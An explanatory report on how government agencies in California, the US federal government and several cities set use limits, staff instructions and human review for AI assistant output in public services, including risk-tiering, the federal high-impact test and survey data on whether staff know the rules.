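# Use limits, staff instructions and human review for AI output in public services

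## How does AI output in a public service reach a member of the public?

Government agencies in many countries now use AI assistants to draft replies to letters, look up rules for call-centre staff, answer questions on websites, summarise case files and translate notices. The assistants make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Agencies try to keep those mistakes from reaching the public by limiting the tasks for which staff may use AI, telling staff what to do with the output, and having people check some of it.

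How well use limits, staff instructions and human review work depends a good deal on how the output reaches the public. A clerk editing an AI-drafted letter can remove a false sentence, but nobody is in a position to do that when a chatbot answers a question outside office hours.

In June 2026 California announced an agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. State agencies, cities and counties can buy access at half price, with free training and technical help, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). Some state agencies were already using Claude. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses it to improve customer service and shorten waits. The Department of Health Care Services, the country's largest Medicaid agency (Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes), uses it for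 internal workflows. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services and the state's technology department use it to find, rank and patch security flaws in state software.

Risk depends on the use case, meaning the one defined task for which an agency uses AI, and the agency's name is a poor guide to it. The emergency office, for example, uses AI for software maintenance, so a mistake would most likely reach the public as an outage or a data leak, not as bad advice during a fire. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025) also rates risk by task. It rates grammar correction and summarising public documents as low risk, and chatbots and coding tools as moderate. Anything that processes personal or confidential data, or that informs safety decisions such as water-treatment ratios, is high risk. On that scale,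 the emergency office's code work would ordinarily be moderate, the same as a resident-facing chatbot, and a Medicaid workflow would become high risk as soon as it processed a patient's records.

### What a language model does

Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Further training makes it more likely to follow instructions and give useful answers. When someone types a question about renewing a licence, the model produces a reply one short piece at a time, and each piece is one that its training made likely to come next.

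Probable statements are mostly true for facts that thousands of documents state in the same way. They are less reliable for rare, local or new details, which are common in public services, such as one county's filing deadline or a fee that went up in July. The training text contains many sentences giving the amount of a fee, so the model can write another with a plausible figure even when it has no reliable figure to draw on. People in the field call this hallucination, and a reader can't detect it from the grammar of the sentence.

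California provides its public employees with an assistant called Poppy, which gives them access to several companies' models. The California Department of Technology's *Terms of Service for Poppy* (2025) requires agencies to warn users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them, because they may be "false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program picks out passages that seem relevant to the question from an approved set of documents and gives them to the model before it writes anything. The model then composes its answer from those passages instead of from its training alone. If the agency changes a fee on its website, the next answer can change too, with no retraining, and the software can display the passage so that a reader can check it. The call-centre tool at California's tax department, which runs on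 Claude, searches more than 16,000 pages of reference material, according to the Governor of California (2025). As a further safeguard for office tools that fetch live web pages, the California Department of Technology says agencies must restrict the search to ca.gov addresses.

Retrieval still leaves room for error. The search may return the page for the wrong permit, or last year's version of the right page. The model may merge two rures or leave out the exception at the end of a paragraph. These errors can be harder to spot than an answer the model made up, because they draw on a real official page.

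Someone has to catch the errors that remain. In review before release, a person reads the output and can change or stop it before it reaches or affects a member of the public. In review after release, a person checks output that has already gone out, often only a sample. From this later check, the agency mostly learns what to fix. The check helps a resident who got a wrong answer only if someone contacts them.

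### Four routes, and where a person can stop an error

The simplest route is an AI draft that an employee edits and sends, such as a reply to a shop owner who has emailed the tax department to ask whether a delivery charge is taxable. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025) describes a tool of this kind for emails, live chats and calls, with agents reviewing the proposed responses. Such a tool is staff-facing, meaning that its output goes to an employee, who decides what to do with it. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) found in a survey of all fifty states and Washington, D.C., that states tend to start with staff-facing tools and automate resident-facing services later.

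When AI drafts an email, the employee can stop an error before sending the reply and usually has time to check the source page. The agency also keeps the text, so a supervisor can sample old replies and write again to anyone who received a bad one. The weakness is that a polished draft looks finished, so an employee with forty more emails to answer may send it without checking.

Staff have much less time on the telephone. Government Technology's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes* describes how the tax department's tool handles a call. The system transcribes the conversation and removes personal information. The assistant works out what the caller is asking, searches the reference material and writes an answer. The agent reads the suggested answer on the screen, decides whether it is correct, and can then pass it on to the caller.

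That agent is the only check before release, and has to do it while the caller waits. The centre's 120 workers answer roughly 800,000 questions a year, more than 6,000 each, and call volume rises by over half in the peak filing months. Speed was also the main argument for the tool. An initial analysis found that it saved 1.5% of agents' time on calls, enough by the department's estimate to answer over 10,000 more calls a year. An agent who opened the underlying page for every suggestion would presumably lose more time than the tool saves. Checking afterwards is also harder than with email, because the caller heard the answer and has no text to reread. A supervisor would need a recording or the transcript.

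A public-facing tool is one whose output a member of the public sees directly. For example, a driver asks a chatbot how to transfer a vehicle title and gets an answer that nobody at the agency has read. California's DMV has run a chatbot called Miles by phone and on the web. It took 13.77 million calls in 2025, according to the Governor's Innovation Fellows Program's *DMV AI in Production* (2026), a slide deck for state employees. About 6.8 million of those ended in self-service, 5.6 million callers asked for a live agent, and 1.4 million left a message. Nebraska's DMV has tried a similar assistant. StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026) reported more than 3,400 referrals to online services and a 20% drop in calls in some areas. Britain's GOV.UK Chat also answers the public directly, as does AskCA, the statewide assistant that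 the Governor of California's *Government, made easier* (2026) introduced in September.

Figures like these count the people who did not need an employee. They include callers who hang up satisfied with a wrong answer as successes, so they do not measure how many people got a correct one.

With a chatbot, staff do most of their checking before launch, when they choose the documents, set the limits and test the answers. Once the tool is running, a guardrail (an automatic check that blocks or redirects a question or an answer) replaces the employee's check. Escalation, which passes the question to a person, can still happen if the software detects trouble or the resident asks for help, but a resident who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask. Staff can read a sample of the logs afterwards. The February 2025 text of California's State Administrative Manual requires agencies to disclose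 that AI generated the content, explain how to contact an employee, and let people opt out and speak to a real person.

In the remaining route, a caseworker reads AI output before making a decision, and the resident sees only the decision. The output may be a summary of a long file, a score, or a translation of a letter in a language the caseworker does not know. The US federal government has a separate category, high-impact AI, for cases where AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

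In a more everyday case, California's DMV has used generative AI since November 2022 to screen requested personalised licence plates for offensive content. The software recommends approval or refusal, and an employee makes the final decision. Staff confirm 90% of the recommendations, according to the Governor's Innovation Fellows Program. Staff reversed under 5%, according to an undated account published by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. The two figures may cover different periods. Neither can show whether the decision was right when the employee and the software agreed.

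An employee can stop an error when making a decision if they check the AI output against what it describes. This is easy with a licence plate, which has only a few characters. But if a summary omits a doctor's letter, nothing in the summary shows that the letter is missing. The employee would have to open the file to find out, and the summary was meant to save them from doing that.

Some systems on this route also send only part of what they process to a person. The fellows' deck describes the DMV's approach as AI assisting and humans deciding, which fits the plates well enough but fits the department's document checker less well. The checker reads the birth certificates, passports and other identity papers that people upload, automatically approves about 62% of them, and sends those that fail to a technician. At 5.4 million documents a year, more than 3 million go through without that manual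 review. Technicians can approve a genuine passport that the software rejected, but they never see a forged one that it accepted.

### What California has published about review

The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026) is a statewide rule that covers all the departments in the Anthropic agreement. It requires employees of executive-branch agencies to review and verify AI output before they use it, and a person must verify the accuracy of any output used for decision making. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* (2026) reported that agencies remain responsible for accuracy and that the state will evaluate deployments case by case.

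A duty to check therefore exists on paper for each of the three uses, but the June announcement describes no review step for any of them. The California Department of Technology's version, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), doesn't describe one either, and offers only the assurance that Claude will assist employees and not replace them. The Governor of California's *California’s latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) listed the same uses again in August and added nothing on review.

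It is unclear how Claude's output reaches the DMV's customers, because "customer service" could mean drafted replies, suggestions during calls or a chatbot. An older set of slides, the California DMV's *Artificial Intelligence at the DMV*, shows the department considering an assistant for contact-centre agents, a question-and-answer chatbot and automatic summaries of calls. The fellows' deck from March 2026 covers six DMV systems and does not connect Claude with any of them. These documents do not show whether an employee reads Claude's output before a driver does.

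"Internal workflows" at the health-care department suggests a staff-facing tool, but that could mean anything from summarising staff meetings, where a mistake does little harm, to summarising eligibility files, where a mistake could lead to someone losing their insurance. The announcements don't specify which kind of work Claude does there. Separately, a department spokesperson told KFF Health News, for its article *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*, that the health plans serving Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, have flexibility in handling members' renewals, including with AI tools.

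More detail is available about the software patching, though it comes from the vendor. The June announcement names the products, Claude Security and Claude Code. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Security* describes a tool that suggests patches which the customer's staff can review and approve, and the company described an earlier version, Claude Code Security, in similar terms. This is how the company designed the product, but the state's announcements do not cover who in Sacramento approves a patch or what tests it must pass first. Unlike call-centre agents, engineers can try a patch on a test copy of the system, and can often reverse it if it breaks something.

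Some of the missing detail is probably in documents the public cannot see. California agencies must generally assess the risk of a generative AI tool before they award a contract for it. On the form for low-risk office tools, they list the intended uses and the safeguards for each. The completed form is confidential, according to the California Department of Technology. Other states also publish little. Code for America found weak public documentation of how states monitor their AI systems and respond to incidents, even in states that publish inventories of the AI they use.

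## How do agencies decide which tasks an AI assistant may do?

Agencies decide what an AI tool may do through a procedure called scoping. California's form for low-risk office tools is one version. Someone in the agency describes the task and asks whom a mistake would affect and how badly. They use the answers to assign a risk level and set conditions, such as a ban on entering personal data or a rule that an employee reads every draft. An official with authority to accept the risk approves or rejects the use, and the agency records the decision. If the use changes, the agency should repeat the process.

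An agency needs to describe a task specifically before it can rate it. "Summarise documents" could mean the minutes of a staff meeting or a patient's medical file, and nobody can rate the two together. Federal agencies report their AI uses to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes the unit of reporting a "specific scenario". An earlier question is whether to use AI for the task at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders skip it and go straight to how they will introduce the system.

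Agencies organise these decisions differently. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) compared about twenty federal compliance plans. The Department of Labor fills in an impact assessment form and keeps it under review, while a working group at the Department of Energy wrote a checklist for spotting the riskiest uses. The Department of Transportation described the most elaborate arrangement, in which a committee on safety, rights and security advises the chief data and AI officer, and a mandatory tracking system records each risk decision and mitigation plan.

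High-impact uses of AI in public services can go unnoticed when agencies record their uses. OMB lets agencies report twenty routine uses collectively, including writing first drafts of communications, summarising long reports and searching agency information. Agencies must still list high-impact uses individually, but someone has to notice that a "first draft" is, for example, a letter stopping a person's benefits, and nothing in the collective entry prompts them to check.

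Agencies can easily forget to reassess an assistant when they change how they use it, because the software may not have changed. Suppose an assistant helps call-centre staff look up rules, and the agency then puts it on its website. The model and documents are the same, but this is a new use case because an employee no longer reads each answer first.

### Five factors that move a task up or down

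Severity is the most obvious factor. A mistake may lead to a wasted trip, or to someone losing their home or their life. Reversibility is a separate factor, since some serious mistakes are easy to undo and some small ones are not. For example, an agency can refund a large overcharge but cannot give back an afternoon someone spent in the wrong queue.

Human review is a realistic safeguard only when staff have enough time to check the AI's output. A caseworker may have two days to consult the file, but a call-centre agent has to respond while the caller waits.

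The number of people reached matters because software repeats its mistakes. A chatbot with the wrong fee gives it to everyone who asks until somebody corrects it, while a clerk's memory slip affects only the people at one window. The California DMV's phone assistant is busy enough that even a rare error would reach a lot of drivers.

The last factor is whether the recipient could spot the error. A shop owner who knows the trade may notice an odd answer about sales tax, but someone who speaks only the language of a translated notice can't check it against the original.

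No standard formula exists for combining these factors. It seems sensible to start from severity and let the other four adjust the result. For example, an agency could apply this approach to a chatbot that tells a driver how to renew a licence, an assistant that drafts an evacuation message during a wildfire, and an assistant that drafts a notice denying someone Medicaid.

| Factor | Licence-renewal answer | Evacuation message | Medicaid denial notice |
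| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Usually a wasted trip or a late fee | Injury or death | Delayed or lost medical care |
| Reversibility | Mostly easy | Often impossible once people have acted | An appeal may restore cover, but not the treatment missed meanwhile |
| Time for checking | None for each answer, plenty before launch | Minutes | Usually hours or days |
| People reached | Everyone who asks that question | Everyone in the alert area, at once | One applicant, or thousands if the template is wrong |
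| Can the recipient spot it? | Often, from the renewal form | Rarely in time | Perhaps a wrong income figure, seldom a wrong legal reason |
| Level | Low to moderate | High | High |

The renewal answer would be low-risk if one employee gave it to one driver. The risk is higher when a chatbot gives it to many drivers and no one reads it first, which fits California's rating of chatbots as moderate risk. Reasonable conditions would be that the chatbot draws its answers from official pages, links to the source and offers an easy way to reach a person.

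The evacuation message and the denial notice are both high-risk, but they need different conditions. A caseworker has time to compare the draft notice with the file before the notice goes out, so the agency can require this. Most of the checking for the evacuation message has to happen before the fire. For instance, the agency can approve templates then, so that an official has to confirm only the place names and the route during the emergency.

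The level also depends on how much of the task the assistant does. If a caseworker has already decided to deny an application and the AI only writes the letter, the AI has not affected the eligibility decision, but it can still get the appeal deadline wrong. A person who misses the real deadline because of the letter may lose coverage.

### The federal test for high-impact AI

US federal agencies work under M-25-21, a memorandum that Russell Vought, the director of OMB, issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Like the EU's AI Act and Canada's directive on automated decisions, it sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. It does not bind states or counties, so it would not govern most evacuation messages or a state's Medicaid letters, but it is the most detailed American example of a rule about which tasks AI may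 do.

Agencies have heavier duties when they use high-impact AI. To decide whether a use is high-impact, an agency must ask whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on access to insurance, housing and critical government services.

Vought states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but adds in a footnote that AI can be part of the process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. For example, a caseworker who denies an application because a model scored it as ineligible is using the output as a principal basis. If the caseworker instead uses AI to find the pay slips in a long file and then decides from the pay slips, the AI's output probably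 isn't a principal basis for the decision.

To help with the sorting, the memorandum lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Four of them bear directly on public services:

- safety-critical functions of emergency services
- the allocation of care in public insurance
- applications for critical federal services and benefits, and decisions about whether someone stays eligible
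- translation, when the response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision

By this standard, the evacuation message and the Medicaid denial are both presumed high-impact, and the renewal answer probably is not. To rebut the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition, and the chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time. The list is a weaker safeguard than it looks, though, because it covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in those areas, so the presumption doesn't apply if an agency has already decided that its AI doesn't serve that role.

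If the label stays, seven minimum practices apply:

1. Test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects real use. An agency with no access to the model itself can put questions to it and check the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment. A reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the tool comments on it, and the official accepting the risk signs it.
3. Monitor the tool for poor performance and harm, with periodic human review where feasible.
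4. Train the staff who operate it to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Provide human oversight suited to the use, and a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal a harmful AI-enabled decision, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

None of these requires an employee to read each output before release. Oversight has to be "suitable", and a footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, where waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose. An agency could therefore comply fully while relying on tests beforehand and checks of sampled outputs afterwards.

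Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency applies the seven practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no numerical limit on scale or duration. A chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

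Under the memorandum, a "significant modification" is a reason to reassess a tool. The term covers changes to the tool's context, scope or purpose as well as to its software, so moving a staff assistant onto a public website would count.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor replied that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the risk information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and that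 nobody had completed an independent review.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some AI systems. The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so those tools no longer had to meet the requirements for high-impact systems. The department's change may have been right, since it is hard to call a general office assistant the basis for any particular decision, but the department gave FedScoop no explanation.

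The Departments of Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Transportation posted no update and did not reply. Transportation had described a thorough procedure the year before. FedScoop found very few waivers. One was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had classed as not high-impact, so the waived practice did not apply to it.

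The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing risk sections. Other changes are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted its risk fields, although the tool had gone into operation in September 2025. The new inventory also showed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the earlier version had listed it as not yet deployed.

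An agency may classify a tool correctly and still use it before all the safeguards are in place. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) described Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. The Department of Homeland Security classified it as high-impact. In January 2026, about eight months after agents started using it, ICE had not finished the impact assessment and had no appeal process.

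### How many uses have agencies reported?

The completed federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI use cases, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is 69% more than the total of 2,133 in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, as of January 2025. GovExec reported growth of 105% because it used a 2024 total of 1,757, which is too low and was probably an early tally.

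The 69% increase in disclosed uses overstates how much more AI agencies are using. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only 1,818 uses, about half of the total, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

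Agencies labelled 445 of the uses (about 12%) high-impact, including 215 at the VA. In 2024, they put 351 uses (16.5%) in the equivalent category under the Biden administration's rules. NASA's several hundred research entries explain part of the drop in share.

The entries include less information about safeguards. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. Brookings published this twelve days after the deadline, so the figure may miss some late updates. An agency may also have completed the test or assessment and left the field blank, but outsiders have no way to tell.

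### Can an agency avoid the duties by changing the label?

Agencies apply the test to their own tools, and a high-impact label means spending more time and staff on a tool. To avoid the label, they may conclude that their AI is never a principal basis for any decision.

FedScoop reported that agencies had presumed 110 AI uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not. In January, the Department of Homeland Security had 46 active uses in this group and 51 that it accepted as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE was not high-impact because it only outputs addresses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 32 had lost their risk label. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason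 was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Part of the trouble is the word "a" in the memorandum's test, which is whether the output is *a* principal basis for a decision. A decision can therefore have several. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told FedScoop for *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that agencies have often reasoned as if a tool escapes the category whenever it doesn't make the decision directly. That is a much higher bar for including a tool than the memorandum sets. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the previous OMB memo used the same phrase and that Homeland Security read it narrowly then too.

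Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier, but it would also cover the tool that finds the pay slips, so agencies would have to carry out seven practices for a search tool.

The best reply to the objection is in guidance on hiring. Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management, writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that the test is "functional, not formal" and that an agency must identify what actually supplied the justification for the decision. If an official reads the application, weighs it against the requirements and would have reached the same result without the AI's summary, the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. If officials in practice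 approve whatever the AI recommends, the AI was a principal basis and the seven practices apply, even where the official procedure includes a review step. For screening, the AI must also cite the documents behind each conclusion, and the agency must check its accuracy by sampling.

On this reading, an agency can't get rid of its duties by relabelling a use, because it exchanges the seven practices for an independent review of every case, which may well be more work. A downgrade also requires a written explanation, and outsiders can challenge it. In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general disputed managers' view that a pilot for flagging possibly fraudulent pandemic loans was not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. Brookings found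 that eight uses had gained a high-impact label, and that 85% of the previously flagged uses that it could match had kept theirs.

The reply interprets the rule convincingly but is weaker as an account of what agencies do. Customs and Border Protection downgraded its traveller tool without publishing an explanation. The loan pilot was missing from the inventory, so readers could not have questioned its label. The independent review also requires staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Department of Agriculture, said of keeping a person in the loop that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was talking about AI agents working inside the department's networks, under tight permissions and continuous monitoring, but a benefits office that has lost caseworkers would have the same difficulty.

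The exemption depends on staff actually reviewing the record, but once the agency drops the label, M-25-21 no longer requires the training and monitoring that would help show whether they do. Kupor's sampling requirement only partly fixes this problem. An agency could remove much of the doubt by logging whether the official opened the underlying file before deciding.

### Cities that name the task, and vendors that set terms

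Some cities list the tasks in their rules, so they mostly don't have to judge how far a decision rested on AI. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) sort uses of city-approved tools into two risk tiers and a list of prohibited uses. Internal emails, meeting summaries, code and first drafts of internal material are low-risk. Drafting or translating anything for the public is medium- to high-risk, as is supporting decisions about services, enforcement or eligibility, though AI may never make the final decision. For medium- to high-risk uses, staff need deep knowledge of the subject to review the output, the city must record the use in a public inventory, and the people affected must get a notice that AI contributed.

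Under these rules, using AI to draft a Medicaid letter falls in the higher tier whether or not the AI influenced the decision. This is simpler than the federal test and also covers a letter that gives the wrong appeal deadline. However, the tiers are coarse. A public notice about library hours is in the same tier as a document that affects safety. "Improving language access" between residents and staff is low-risk but translating public-facing content is not, so a clerk translating a reply to a resident could reasonably choose either tier.

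San Francisco's prohibited uses include deepfakes, invented survey respondents, reliance on AI to review legal or regulatory issues, and official documents or decisions without expert human review. Pittsburgh began with much broader bans. Rich Lord of the news site PublicSource obtained an early city policy that banned any application affecting residents' rights or safety, and any staff use of generative AI for decisions or incident reports. The policy also included the instruction "Don't ask Generative AI for knowledge."

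That instruction would rule out both the licence-renewal answer and the denial notice. It was a reasonable precaution against a model answering from its training alone, and it left staff with little need to judge risk levels. It makes less sense for a retrieval tool that shows the official page beside its answer. The policy dates from when staff were using ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and Pittsburgh may have replaced it since.

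Vendors can also limit uses through the terms on which they supply a model. Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to drop their contracts with the company and stop using its software, GovExec reported in April 2026. Claude appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventory, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services, so the disagreement over military uses also affected civilian offices. An agency that objects to a vendor's limit can look for another vendor, but a city's ban on a task applies whichever product staff use.

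## What are staff told to do with AI output, and do they know the rules?

Once an agency has approved a task, employees need to know what to do with the assistant's output. The City and County of San Francisco attaches instructions to each of its risk tiers. Rules published by four other governments cover most of the same points: *Generative AI Guidelines* (City of San José, California, 2025), *Generative AI Guidance* (City of Long Beach, California, November 2025 version), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Procedures* (Town of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, 2025), and *Enterprise Use and Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Massachusetts Executive Office of Technology Services and Security, 2025). Massachusetts also answers employees' questions about ChatGPT in its *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*.

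| | Tools | Data staff may enter | Checking | Unfamiliar subjects | Disclosure and logging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City and County of San Francisco | Copilot Chat and other city-licensed tools; consumer tools need the department's approval | Depends on the tool | "verify links and sources" | "Only work with content you know well" | For public-facing or sensitive work, an inventory entry, plus a notice if AI contributed substantially |
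| City of San José | City-issued tools; others through a separate work account | Only public information, unless the city issued the tool | "via multiple sources", such as official city documents | Allowed, if staff verify before applying what they learn | Label on images, video, audio and some text; one anonymous form per type of use |
| City of Long Beach | Copilot Chat after training; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude while under review; many AI meeting assistants banned | Nothing sensitive or private outside Copilot Chat | "via multiple sources" | No rule | Encouraged |
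| Town of Chapel Hill | Town-approved tools, after consulting the department director | Nothing sensitive in any tool | All output, before official use | No rule | No general duty |
| Massachusetts | Tools in a state catalogue; ChatGPT only under a state licence | Personal data only after consulting legal and security staff | Continuous fact-checking and "multi-level internal review" | Staff may use ChatGPT for research | Conspicuous label, with details of the review |

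All five hold the employee responsible for errors. Long Beach compares AI to autocorrect. If autocorrect changes a word and alters the meaning, the writer is still responsible for the text. Making staff responsible gives them a reason to check AI output but does not set aside time for checking.

Chapel Hill's data rule is the easiest to remember, but it stops staff from using AI to draft a reply from a resident's file. San Francisco allows more, but its staff have to know how sensitive a document is and which tool may receive it. They may enter data up to level 4 on the city's scale into Copilot Chat, but only up to level 3 into ChatGPT Enterprise. A clerk who uses both could break the rule by pasting a paragraph of level 4 data into ChatGPT by mistake.

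The cities also disagree about whether staff may use AI on subjects they don't know. San Francisco forbids it because people can spot errors only in material they understand. San José lets staff ask for a simple explanation of a new topic, and gives quantum mechanics as an example. Both positions make sense for different tasks. A new employee can learn from an explanation and check it later, but shouldn't send a resident a letter about a rule they just learned from the assistant and haven't checked.

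### Labels and logs

San Francisco's notice to affected people must state that staff used generative AI, name the tool and version, confirm that staff reviewed the work, and give a contact for corrections. Under a city law, Chapter 22J, departments also disclose in an inventory which AI systems they have and what they use them for. Massachusetts suggests adding a line that names the person who reviewed and edited a summary, which is more useful to an auditor than saying only that "staff" did so.

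San José requires a label on text only if AI wrote all of it or if it still reads like AI. The rule typically doesn't apply once an employee has edited a draft, so ordinary AI-assisted letters carry no label. The city can't identify them from its usage form either, because the form is anonymous and staff fill it in once for each type of use. The guidelines are inconsistent, since their worked example of an ordinary email ends with a line crediting ChatGPT.

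Long Beach used to require staff to cite and log their AI use. Since May 2025 it has only encouraged them to do both, and it now describes citing or sharing every instance as "impractical". That is fair for public labels, since readers would soon ignore a label on every email. But a supervisor needs to be able to find AI-drafted replies to sample them. An automatic internal record would make this possible without adding anything to the replies themselves.

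### Which instructions can an agency audit?

An agency can audit an instruction if a second person, looking at the finished work and its records, could tell whether the employee followed it. "Verify links and sources" mostly meets this test. A supervisor can open each link and see whether the page supports the sentence, although this doesn't prove that the employee opened it too. Long Beach's training requirement is easy to audit because there is a signed form. An agency can also easily audit San José's rule that facts in public documents need a source the public could find.

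Other instructions fail the test. Long Beach expects staff to "exercise judgement", San José calls for "a healthy dose of skepticism", and San Francisco asks for "extra caution" with sensitive work. Massachusetts requires staff to "reasonably evaluate" what the AI produces. An employee who glanced at a draft for five seconds could claim to have followed all of these instructions, and a supervisor would struggle to show otherwise.

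Agencies still need some instructions of this kind, because no checklist covers everything. San José reminds staff that Vanderbilt University faced a heavy backlash for using ChatGPT to write an email about a school shooting. Using ChatGPT for such an email would be a bad idea even if every fact in it were correct.

The instruction to "fact-check via multiple sources" doesn't specify which facts to check or how many sources to use, and it is the wrong standard for much of what residents ask about. For a licence fee, the only authoritative source is the agency's current fee schedule, even if three websites repeat last year's figure. San José partly fixes this by listing official city documents and peer-reviewed journals as trustworthy and sending staff to a supervisor about anything else. The Massachusetts policy is similarly vague about "multi-level internal review". It doesn't set the number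 of levels or specify which content needs them, and the staff FAQ mentions only the employee's own check.

For an employee who drafts email replies about licences, "carefully review, verify, and fact-check" could become:

1. Open the current official page for every fee, deadline, eligibility rule and contact detail in the draft.
2. Correct anything that differs from the page. If you can't find a claim on an official page, delete it or ask your supervisor.
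3. Reread the resident's message and make sure the reply answers each question.
4. Save the page addresses and your name with the reply.

A supervisor could then pull twenty replies a month, open the saved pages and count the mistakes. The steps would probably take a few minutes per reply, so they suit email better than phone calls.

San José's translation advice is close to this standard. Staff should have a fluent speaker of both languages confirm a translation wherever possible. If nobody has verified it, the document must carry a warning in the language of the translation. The city also lists a fallback it calls "suboptimal", in which staff open a new chat and have ChatGPT translate the text back. This check is weak because the model can translate a wrong term back into the right English word, which hides the mistake. Chapel Hill's guidelines tell staff not to use generative AI for translation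 and refer them to separate guidance.

### Do public employees know the rules?

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent survey on this, reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* They questioned 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025: 999 in the UK, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 in seven EU countries. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used an English questionnaire in every country. They did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. People who sign up for online surveys are probably more comfortable with AI than their colleagues, so the figures for AI use are likely to be somewhat high.

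Across the whole sample, 68% of respondents had used generative AI at work. In the EU countries, 65% had, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Many of these workers were presumably using consumer tools without instructions from their employer. More than half of all respondents said there wasn't enough guidance.

The researchers also asked about eleven national and international frameworks and guidelines. More than half of respondents in every profession knew none of them, except in technology, where the figure was 33%. Only 8% of British respondents knew the UK government's framework for generative AI, which had been public for over a year.

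Frontline staff used generative AI at least as much as other staff (71% against 64%) but knew less about the guidelines. The paper calls the difference in use not significant in one place and slight in another, so it is weak evidence that frontline staff use AI more. The difference in awareness matters more, because frontline staff deal with the public. They mostly use AI for emails, documents and meeting notes, and seldom while working directly with the public, but some of those emails presumably go to residents.

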